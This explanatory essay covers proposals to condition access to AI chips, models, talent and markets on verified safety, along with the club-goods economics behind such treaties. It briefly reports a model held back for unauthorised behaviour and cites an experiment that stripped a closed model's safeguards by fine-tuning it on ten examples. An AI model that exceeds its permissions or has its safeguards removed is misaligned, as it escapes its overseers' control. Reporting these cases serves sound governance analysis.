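# Making access to AI chips, models, talent and markets depend on verified safety

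## What is being made conditional, and on what?

Conditional access to AI means that a supplier provides chips, models or some other benefit only while the recipient meets stated conditions. Suppose a government orders 100,000 advanced AI chips from a foreign manufacturer for a national data centre. The manufacturer needs a permit from its own government to ship them, and officials there first ask for proof of safe practice: which developers will use the chips, how they test their models before release, and who outside the company checks the results. The officials allow the shipment if the answers satisfy them, but they can stop the next delivery if a later inspection finds untested models.

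On a larger scale, that exchange would give chips, advanced models, skilled people and customers to countries and companies that can show they develop AI safely. Everyone else would go without or pay more. Whether this could work depends on easily overlooked questions, such as who controls the thing on offer and whether the condition has anything to do with safety.

### The four benefits

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. An order of 100,000 chips is substantial but well short of what a leading developer has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company uses about 1.7 million chips. Chip makers and the governments that license their exports control new supply, while a few very large companies control most of the existing stock. By Epoch AI's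 count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A developer can therefore lose compute when a cloud company ends a contract, as well as when a government blocks a sale.

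The next benefit is access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Customers usually use these models over the internet, on servers run by the maker or a cloud partner, and the maker can close an account. Governments have begun to share that control. In June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release and let officials approve access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can take back the downloaded copies.

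Talent is an unusual thing to withhold because nobody owns the people who know how to build these systems. Governments decide who may enter and work, and some also control what a foreign engineer may see on the job. In the United States, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the country counts as an export, according to *Deemed exports* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The rule exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens. The bureau does not regulate hiring, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, so a company may employ a foreign engineer but still need a licence before showing her controlled code.

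With markets, the fourth benefit, the roles are reversed because the seller wants customers and the buyers' government can keep the seller out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A government with no chip industry and no leading AI developer can therefore still have bargaining power if enough people in its territory buy AI.

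Money could also serve as a reward. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list financial proceeds, development resources and access to finished systems as things that leading AI countries might share. Money has an advantage over chips because chips given as a reward for safety also make the recipient better able to build a dangerous model. Clare and colleagues count the spread of risky capabilities among the main drawbacks of sharing. This risk is one reason to keep checking after chips are delivered.

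### Who bargains with whom

The imagined chip order involves several bargains at once. In the state-to-state bargain, two governments agree on terms, and the buying government answers for what developers on its territory do. In the state-to-company bargain, a government directly tells a manufacturer which exports need permission, or tells a developer what it must do before selling to the public. In the supplier-to-customer bargain, a cloud company rents out compute, or a developer sells the use of its model, under a contract that either side can end.

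Governments can also enlist the supplier. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out compute act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on a government's behalf. A cloud company would keep records of large customers, verify who they are and roughly what they are running, and cut off those without a required licence. It already has the billing records and usage data, from which it can tell that a customer is probably training a very large model. But it would need direct access to the customer's code and data to verify that the customer ran a particular safety test.

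The party that promises to meet a condition may not be the party that has to keep it, so it matters which relationship the condition is attached to. A government can sign an agreement in good faith while a company within its borders violates it. Stopping all chip sales to the country would then harm its universities and hospitals as well as the company, but acting against the company alone would leave the government with little reason to supervise anyone. In other cases, the supplier and the customer are the same firm. Google owns the chips on which its own AI division trains models, so no outside compute provider can refuse it service. Heim and colleagues would extend providers' duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, but the company would then be policing its own research, and a regulator would have to enforce those duties.

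### Safety, security and political conditions

People use "safety" and "security" loosely, and sometimes as synonyms. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines safety as a system working without causing significant harm, whether by accident or through misuse, and security as protecting the system and its surroundings against theft, tampering and disruption. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. If someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, that is misuse and so a safety matter under the first definition, but a security matter under the second.

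The purpose of the requirement is a better guide than either for judging a bargain over access. A safety condition aims to prevent serious harm, including harm through misuse, by setting requirements for how developers build, test or release AI. A security condition aims to prevent theft, use by a rival, or diversion (passing controlled goods to someone the seller's government did not authorise). Demands for political alignment concern which side a country takes, including whose equipment it buys and whose initiatives it joins. (This is separate from AI researchers' use of "alignment" to mean making a model behave as its developers intend.) The table applies each kind of condition to the order for 100,000 chips.

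| Condition | What officials might ask of the buyer | What a fully compliant buyer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test models for dangerous abilities before release and let outsiders check the results | Lose a well-tested model to a thief |
| Security | Guard the data centre, report where the chips are, and never resell them | Train and release a dangerous model |
| Political alignment | Stop buying from a rival power and back the seller's diplomacy | Run untested models in an unguarded building |

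The categories overlap. Lin and colleagues treat security as a foundation for safety, because an attacker who gets into a system can disable its safeguards, and a developer that cannot protect a model can promise little about how anyone will use it. But guards and location reports give no evidence about what a model will do when its owner runs it as intended.

In practice, chip policy has leaned towards security. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress in April 2026 that aims to stop chips from being shipped illegally or diverted to foreign adversaries. An earlier US rule let data-centre operators exceed national chip limits only if they met strict security standards and reporting duties (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Motives can also overlap. Clare and colleagues list winning partners away from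 a rival and drawing countries into common safety standards as separate reasons for sharing AI, but both can appeal to the same official.

If a government accepts strict requirements for guards and paperwork in return for chips, the deal shows that chips can secure those measures. It doesn't show whether chips could also secure a six-month delay in releasing a profitable model, which would probably be harder because the delay costs more and is more difficult to check.

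### Rewards, penalties and licences

Whether a condition on chip sales is a reward or a threat depends on what the buyer expected. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, the political scientist David Baldwin defines a reward as an improvement on what the recipient expected when the attempt at influence began, and a penalty as a loss relative to that expectation. A $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200. By that standard, an offer of 100,000 chips in return for a safety audit is a reward to a government that had no prospect of getting them, but a threat to one that has bought chips freely for years.

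Expectations also change. Once a data centre depends on yearly deliveries, its operators plan around the next one, and the supplier can threaten to withhold what began as a reward. Conversely, a government can impose a ban and then offer to lift it, making ordinary trade look like a reward.

Baldwin points out that promises tend to cost more when they succeed and threats when they fail. If the target complies with probability *p*, a promised reward that costs *R* to deliver has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and a threat that costs *C* to carry out has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *R* and *C* are both 100 and compliance is 90% likely, the promise costs 90 on average and the threat 10. If compliance is only 20% likely, the promise costs 20 and the threat 80. Threats are therefore a practical way to enforce ordinary criminal law, because most people obey it anyway. Baldwin infers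 that rewards deserve more use between states, where compliance is less likely, than their reputation for softness suggests.

Chips do not fit this scheme neatly, because a manufacturer earns money by delivering the "reward" and loses a sale when its government withholds it. When the buyer complies, the seller's side mainly takes on the risk that the chips end up doing harm. A government that wants the export revenue therefore has a motive to find that the buyer passed the test.

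Baldwin also suggests, among other differences, that threats provoke resistance and damage cooperation on other issues, while rewards are usually easier to justify. He offers these largely as hypotheses, and researchers have been slow to test the ones about rewards. *Identifying Positive Sanctions* (2024) notes that scholars still pay far less attention to inducements than to punitive sanctions.

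A licence requirement blocks a transaction until officials approve it, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant. To impose a penalty, officials have to detect a breach and prove it, whereas under a licence the applicant has to produce the evidence, and an official who is unsure can wait. Whether refusal counts as a punishment again depends on what the applicant expected. The weakness of a licence is that it controls only future shipments, so chips that have already arrived keep running.

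### Why anyone would want such a bargain

Safety work costs the developer that does it, while the protection reaches everyone. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it to a stable climate: one country's enjoyment leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut a country out. Each developer and each government then has a reason to let others do the work, which is free riding, and the total falls short of what all of them would prefer. Chips and specialised staff are different, because a supplier can refuse them to a particular buyer. The bargain ties the two together. No one can exclude a careless country from a safer world, but someone can exclude it from a chip order. (Economists call a benefit that members share and outsiders can be denied a club good, and have a theory of when such clubs hold together.)

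Safety work has recently taken computing power and delayed development at OpenAI. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In September it held back a finished model because of unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI did all this with no foreign government's chips at stake, so free riding does not eliminate safety work. Blomquist and colleagues allow that an actor with enough at stake may provide a shared good alone. But competition still limits how much safety work a company will do. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 stated that the company "may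 adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025).

Economic models can estimate how much diverting compute to safety research would reduce risk, though their inputs are judgments about a hypothetical future. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if a developer goes at full speed. In the model, diverting compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%, but reduces the services customers receive over the period by 11.5%. The customers and the developer bear this loss, even though the lower risk benefits the whole world.

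A companion model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals. Three developers race through the same period in 18 months, while a common rule on research effort, chosen for their joint benefit, would stretch it to 69 months. The contest to arrive first accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. The rest comes from free riding, because each developer ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

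In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put a quarter of its compute into safety research, without restricting the race, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Under the common rule on research effort, it falls to 4.1%. If the model is even roughly right, a seller who asks only for proof of safety work leaves out the more valuable condition, which concerns how fast the buyer is moving.

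## Who has proposed tying AI access to safety, and how would it work?

Since 2023, researchers have published several detailed plans for tying AI access to safety. Most would require a country to supervise its AI developers, and one would require it to stop building more capable models. Any such plan must settle who belongs, what members must do, what they get in return, who checks on them, and what happens if they break the rules.

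### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these designs, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A few states could found it and admit others as they qualified. To earn a certificate, a country would write the organisation's minimum standards into law and show that its regulator could enforce them. In return, it would be able to trade with other certified countries, which would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and goods made using AI trained there. Certified countries could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. A certificate would not guarantee a supply of chips, since exporters might have other reasons to refuse.

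The standards could take the form of licences. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country would require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that make up a training run). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The country would also license companies that train on a large scale and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and a licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The imagined order for 100,000 chips is a hundred times the data-centre threshold, so the buyer's government would be responsible for licensing the data centre that used them.

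National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would assess the regulators. One reason for the two layers is that Trager and colleagues expect international inspectors with direct access to the leading developers would probably end up spreading those developers' methods. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

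A country that let its standards slip would lose its certificate and the trade that depends on it. Punishments like this often fail because each trading partner would rather someone else bore the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade ban a condition of certification. If country A lost its certificate, country B would have to stop selling it chips or lose its own certificate. A government that wanted to spare A would have to get the rules changed, which is harder than quietly doing nothing. But the arrangement depends on the largest markets staying in. If one or two left, others might stop enforcing the bans, and Trager and colleagues accept that the agreement might not survive.

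### Clubs built on the chip supply

Two plans from 2024 rely more heavily on chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club centered on the United States and its democratic allies, because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms. Members would regulate dangerous frontier models at home and keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models from non-members. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits with those that gained little, which would compensate poorer countries for accepting the restrictions.

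Inspectors from a central organisation would check compliance, and members would review one another. O'Keefe also expects powerful members to use their intelligence services, as they do already. The club could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

Belfield (2024) proposes a narrower bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The title refers to the nuclear inspection agency and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which both 2024 plans take as a model. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found compliant. Compliance could eventually require risk assessments before large training runs, reports on how data centres are used, and a regulator's approval before release. Members would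 stop supplying a country that did not comply, and reassess if it complied again. Belfield thinks losing this supply would hurt because new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a stockpile soon goes out of date.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases, with safety conditions in the last. First, each chip gets an identity number and an entry in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. The second phase adds random audits, and the third adds security features on the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm their location. These three phases mainly guard against smuggling and theft. In the fourth, members would withhold chips from countries that don't follow the agency's safeguards. Governments could therefore complete the first three phases and still have attached only security conditions to their exports.

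Both plans mostly either grant access or deny it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds caps on how many chips a buyer may purchase. A multilateral council would set the terms, and national export agencies would consider the buyer, the intended use and the size of the order. Officials might then allow a buyer with a patchy record 20,000 chips instead of 100,000, which is an easier decision than a complete ban.

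### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the idea of certifying frontier AI development as safe. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) safe. If they are right, a safety certificate would reassure people without good reason.

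Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would apply well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods gradually weaken any limit on computing power. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and 4 × 10²¹ after five, at which point a developer could do it without telling anyone.

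The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other country. Members could go on using existing AI, and the coalition might offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, and the two leading powers would also gather their own intelligence. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. If a country refused or cheated, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI development by other means.

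This takes the limit on speed, which greatly lowered risk in Gan's model, about as far as it can go. Members also have to give up a great deal, because they lose better models and not just the freedom to build them carelessly. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more flexible version. It would let a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) audit developers above a compute threshold and pause their work if the risk was unacceptable. The threshold is far from settled. In the treaty proposals the paper reviews, regulation begins at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

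### Chips with built-in records

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in the proposal *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that keeping chips from outsiders may push AI development out of sight. Gomes points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, and to DeepSeek's success despite US export controls. These cases show that controls leak, but not how many more chips the same buyers would have obtained without the controls.

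Gomes would allow wider export of chips that carry a tamper-resistant module recording how their owners use them. Much of the bargain is with manufacturers, who would face fewer export restrictions on certified chips. Buyers would accept three rules. Their chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, to prevent secret copying. The chips would have to report at regular intervals or lose some of their capability.

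Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union or ASEAN, would check the records so that rich countries did not do all the policing. A first offence would bring closer monitoring, and repeated violations could lead to a suspended certificate and then to export controls.

These initial rules would reveal a large training run but wouldn't prevent it, even if the resulting model were dangerous. Gomes keeps them light because strict rules could drive users towards ungoverned chips. An international body could later also require proof of safety testing. Chips already in use would keep running for years with few or no such controls. The plan also needs the cooperation of Nvidia, which designs most frontier chips, and TSMC, which makes them. A government that could switch off chips remotely might use that power against a commercial rival or its own critics, so Gomes would require several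 parties to approve any shutdown.

The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Who belongs | What is required | What is granted | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Any country that earns a certificate | Meet minimum standards, possibly through licensing | Trade in AI products, and possibly chips | National regulators, assessed by the organisation | Loss of certificate and trade |
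| Chips for Peace | US and democratic allies first; most others may join | Regulate dangerous models, share benefits, keep chips from outsiders | Frontier hardware and software, plus shared benefits | Central inspectors, other members, intelligence services | Expulsion |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing allies, then compliant buyers | Follow an international agency's safeguards | Large orders of advanced chips | International AI Agency | No new chips until compliance returns |
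| US–China halt | US and China lead; all countries invited | Stop large training runs and some research | Continued use of existing AI | Inspectors and national intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Auditable chips | Makers and buyers of certified chips | Install or accept recording modules | Wider sales and easier purchases | Regional authorities | Closer monitoring, suspension, then export controls |

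### Allies only, or China too?

Belfield expects a club of US allies that excludes China. The main chip-producing countries are already allies and coordinate their export controls. China objects to those controls, while the United States and its partners fear that shared inspections would help Chinese spies. Belfield sees a drawback to leaving China out, because a forum that included every leading AI country would make it harder for one to undercut the others on safety.

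Scher and colleagues think the decisive problem with a pause is that competitors outside it would catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

Much of this disagreement arises because the plans are meant to prevent different things. A club of allies could do a lot to stop a country without its own chip industry from attracting AI companies with lax rules. It could do much less about a race between the two leading AI powers, because the rival it most needs to restrain is outside the club. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies should join, and notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. If China succeeded, the allies would have less bargaining power.

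Belfield also argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would treat China better than the 2024 export controls did, since China could regain access by proving compliance. Gomes recounts that in August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. This makes the agreement's offer somewhat less appealing, because buyers who can get chips through such a deal have less reason to let in safety inspectors.

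A small club is quicker to set up, and its members are more willing to share information, but outsiders are less likely to see its rules as legitimate or to follow them. As a compromise, Trager and colleagues suggest that allies could hold each other to strict standards while a wider group accepted minimum ones.

### Should the rules bind governments or companies?

Certifying whole countries does not settle what to do about a single reckless company. Belfield proposes that governments also apply the condition at home, letting companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they submit to government oversight. A government could then cut off a reckless company before the whole country lost its supply. Trager and colleagues consider also making exports depend on foreign monitoring of individual companies, but warn that this would be controversial and would make a national certificate less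 valuable.

Neither approach works well when a government develops the AI itself. Trager and colleagues leave out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use, because they expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought arms control would take longer. O'Keefe's plan covers frontier systems more generally but, as O'Keefe admits, works best when private companies do most of the development. A government that sees AI as vital to national security may be lenient with its leading company or build the models itself. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would cover state projects, which is one reason it needs such intrusive inspections.

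### Sharing finished services or the means to build them

A country rewarded with chips or model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model) could take them and then leave, and O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing would let a member do this. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, thought that shared access to advanced AI might persuade countries to accept common rules, but that the technology's dangerous uses could limit how widely anyone could distribute it.

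One reply is to give countries monitored access to a model instead of its weights. A health ministry could analyse medical records with a frontier model without holding the weights, and the supplier could close the account if the country broke its promises. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised access of this kind, help with adapting models to local needs, and computing capacity reserved for running models rather than training them.

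Monitored access can still be unsafe. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it further on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. A supplier would have to restrict or check such customisation, even though adapting a model to local needs is part of the offer's appeal.

Some countries also want to build AI themselves. Clare and colleagues describe technological self-determination as a separate motive for benefit sharing, and finished services may do little to satisfy it. Depending on a foreign supplier would also give that supplier's government influence over the recipient. A government enforcing a safety bargain wants that influence, but the recipient may want to avoid it.

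The market may already provide much of what a club would offer. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for using advanced models are falling quickly. A government that can already get a good enough model cheaply and without inspections has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a discount on a better one. Chips are a stronger incentive, but supplying them is riskier.

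## When does excluding outsiders make a club hold together?

How much a country will give up to join a club depends on what it would miss by staying outside. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, first for swimming pools and golf courses and later for treaties. Most of their treaty models concern pollution, where a few governments pay to clean up and everyone benefits from the cleaner air. AI safety has a similar structure, so these models are a good starting point, but some of their assumptions fit carbon dioxide better than chips.

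### Sharing a swimming pool

Economic theory before 1965 mostly dealt with two extremes: private goods such as a sandwich, which only one person can eat, and public goods such as national defence, which protects everybody in a country. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) covers the many goods in between by treating the number of people who share a good as a choice. A new member of a swimming club lowers everyone else's fees but makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting people as long as the saving from one more member outweighs the extra crowding.

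Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year to run, split equally among *n* members who each value using it at 600 − 4*n* dollars. With 25 members, each values the pool at $500 and pays $400, for a gain of $100. With 50 members, the value falls to $400 but the fee falls to $200, so the gain rises to $200. With 100 members, crowding cuts the value to $200 and the fee is $100, so the gain falls back to $100. The best number of members is 50. As the Fraser Institute explains in *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), a club can also build a bigger pool, so it has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together. In Buchanan's model, the swimmers are identical and join to use the pool, not for each other's company.

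An AI club would get crowded too. A chip that goes to one country can't go to another, so new members compete with old ones until manufacturers build more. (Strictly speaking, chips are therefore private goods, and members share permission to buy them. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as purer examples of club goods, because one more user takes nothing from the others.) Each new member is also another place from which someone could smuggle chips or steal a model.

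A club might therefore stay small if its members only wanted to benefit from advanced AI. But to prevent a catastrophe, it needs to include every country that could cause one, even if admitting them leaves the existing members with fewer chips.

### Why safety needs something attached to it

Buchanan's theory implies that a club providing a good that never gets crowded, such as safety, is always too small, because each new contributor lowers the cost for the rest and harms nobody. But outsiders enjoy a safer world even if they don't contribute, so they have little reason to do so.

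Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates how little countries do to cut emissions when each acts alone. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm worth γ to the whole world, and country *i* suffers a share θᵢ of it, equal to its share of the world economy, then the country will spend up to θᵢ × γ to avoid emitting the tonne, although the world would benefit if it spent up to γ. Countries' average effort, weighted by size, is the sum of the θᵢ², as a fraction of the effort that would be best for everyone. This fraction would be 10% for ten equal countries, and is about 12% with countries' actual sizes.

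By the same formula, two countries that each suffered half the harm would make half the best effort. If harm from AI falls on countries roughly in proportion to their size, free riding might therefore be milder between two leading AI powers than among the nearly 200 countries that emit carbon dioxide.

Nordhaus gives four conditions for a successful club. There has to be something worth sharing, every member has to come out ahead after paying its dues, members have to be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member should want to leave. Safety alone doesn't meet the exclusion condition, so the plans from Trager, O'Keefe, Belfield and others attach it to chips, models or trade, and members do safety work in return for access. Compute looks especially suitable, and Scholefield and colleagues repeat an earlier description of it as "detectable, excludable,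 and quantifiable".

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Governments could also sign a safety treaty that doesn't make access to chips depend on compliance. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studies agreements that no court or police force can enforce, so they last only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In Barrett's models, such a treaty achieves little when many countries share the problem, whether they decide once or meet repeatedly.

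The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version of the one-decision model with ten identical countries. Each country benefits from the total clean-up *Q* and pays for its own part *q*, so its payoff is 10*Q* − 0.125*q*². A country acting alone cleans up 40 units. Treaty members maximize their combined payoff, so each member cleans up 120 units in a three-country treaty and 400 in a ten-country treaty.

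| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has two members, an outsider gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and by assumption it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. A treaty of all ten would be far better for everyone, but any one of them could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

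The members might threaten to punish anyone who leaves. In the repeated version, they could agree to stop cooperating forever once somebody cheats, which should be enough of a threat if governments value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But the FAO points out that after someone has cheated, everybody would do better to forgive and start again. In the ten-country example, each of the nine injured countries would get 3,800 a year by continuing the punishment and 20,000 by resuming cooperation. The cheat can see this too, so the threat is not believable.

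*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) requires that countries actually want to carry out their threats. In its simple game, each country either cooperates or does not. Suppose a country gives up 5 by cooperating, and every country, including itself, receives 2 as a result. If three countries all cooperate, each receives 6 and gives up 5, for a gain of 1. If one quits, the other two would each receive 4 and give up 5 by continuing, so they stop as well. The quitter would then lose its gain of 1, and knowing this, it stays.

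With four countries, each gains 3 from cooperating. If one quits, the other three still gain 1 each by carrying on, so they do, and the quitter's payoff rises from 3 to 6. Cooperation is now worth more, but the threat to abandon it no longer deters quitting. If each act of cooperation gives every country only 0.03 instead of 2, a treaty among 167 countries can hold, but each gains just 0.01. Barrett's general result is that cooperation among all the world's countries can last only when they have little to gain from it.

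These models assume that countries are identical and that members can punish a deserter only by cooperating less. The size of a stable treaty also depends heavily on the shape of the cost and benefit functions. The FAO gives formulas under which a stable treaty includes anywhere from no countries to all of them, though large treaties again appear only when cooperation adds little. Under the ten-country model's formula, both countries sign when only two share the problem. That is encouraging for a deal between the United States and China, but only until other countries catch up, which Scher and colleagues thought might take a couple of years.

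### Threatening to cut off trade

Members can punish outsiders more effectively by withholding something unrelated to the problem, such as trade. In the ten-country example, the last country gains 12,600 by leaving, so it would stay if it also lost 15,000 in trade by leaving.

With such sanctions in place, every country prefers to join if enough others do, as Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, drawing on a 1997 model of trade sanctions. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, each trading partner is worth 1 a year, and the treaty's rules cost a member 3 a year. Members refuse to trade with outsiders. If only two countries have joined, joining would cost a third country 10 (seven lost partners plus 3 for the rules), while staying out would cost it 2. If eight have joined, joining would cost a ninth country 4, while staying out would cost it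 8. Ignoring the benefits of the treaty itself, a country does better by joining once more than six others have joined.

No country wants to be the first member of such a club. In the 1997 model, the treaty takes effect only after a minimum number of countries have signed, so early signatories risk nothing. If the threat to restrict trade with non-members is credible, every country can end up joining, and no trade has to be restricted.

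Outsiders may not believe the threat of exclusion, though. Eichner and Pethig (2015) model an embargo against free riders when countries differ in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffer. Depending on these differences, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases the threat of an embargo would hold a global agreement together if it were credible, but it isn't, because members would prefer not to carry it out. Payments among members can sometimes make the threat credible.

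### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus provides the most detailed test of this idea, using data on emissions, trade and the cost of cutting pollution. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Members of a climate club agree to put a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tests all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariffs, from 0% to 10%.

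For each combination, a computer program searches for a stable club, meaning one where no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving together. It starts with an initial set of members, picks regions at random, and switches them in or out. If all the switched regions are better off, it keeps the change and tries again. There are 32,768 possible clubs, and the program finds a stable one in 38 of the 44 combinations.

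No region joins when the tariff is zero. With a small tariff, some regions join if the carbon price is modest, but none do if it is high.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |

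At a carbon price of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions grows much faster than the cuts. In a simple version of the model, the cost rises with the square of the reduction, so a 72% cut (at $100) costs sixteen times as much as an 18% cut (at $25). The tariff hurts outsiders no more than it does at $25, so most regions would rather pay it than make the cuts.

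At $50 a ton, countries acting separately would gain $63 billion a year from their climate policies, while the most successful club would gain $312 billion. Nordhaus also simulates the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, starting with its original members. The treaty had no penalty for outsiders, and in every simulation it collapses until each country does only what it would have done alone.

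If the carbon price is $25, there is no tariff, and the other rich countries have joined, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining, because its emissions cuts would cost slightly more than the climate damage it avoids. It would gain $7 billion a year by staying out, mostly from other countries' cuts, so staying out is better by $8.2 billion a year.

A 4% tariff on nonmembers would change the best choice for the United States from staying out to joining. It would lose $8.6 billion outside the club and gain $35.5 billion inside, a difference of $44.1 billion. The tariff raises the net benefit of joining by $52.3 billion, of which only $15.6 billion comes from escaping members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion, or 70%, is what the United States would earn from charging tariffs on the countries still outside. A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers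 cut their prices to keep its business.

### What changes with chips

A chip club would not have that second source of gain, because refusing to sell chips loses export revenue. Nordhaus accepts that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and chose tariffs partly for that reason. If the American tariffs in the example raised no money, the United States would still be better off joining, but by $7.4 billion a year instead of $44.1 billion. If enforcement cost it more than $7.4 billion a year in lost sales, it would do better outside. The finding that no region joins without a penalty probably applies to AI too, since it depends only on free riding, but the finding that a small penalty is enough applies much less well.

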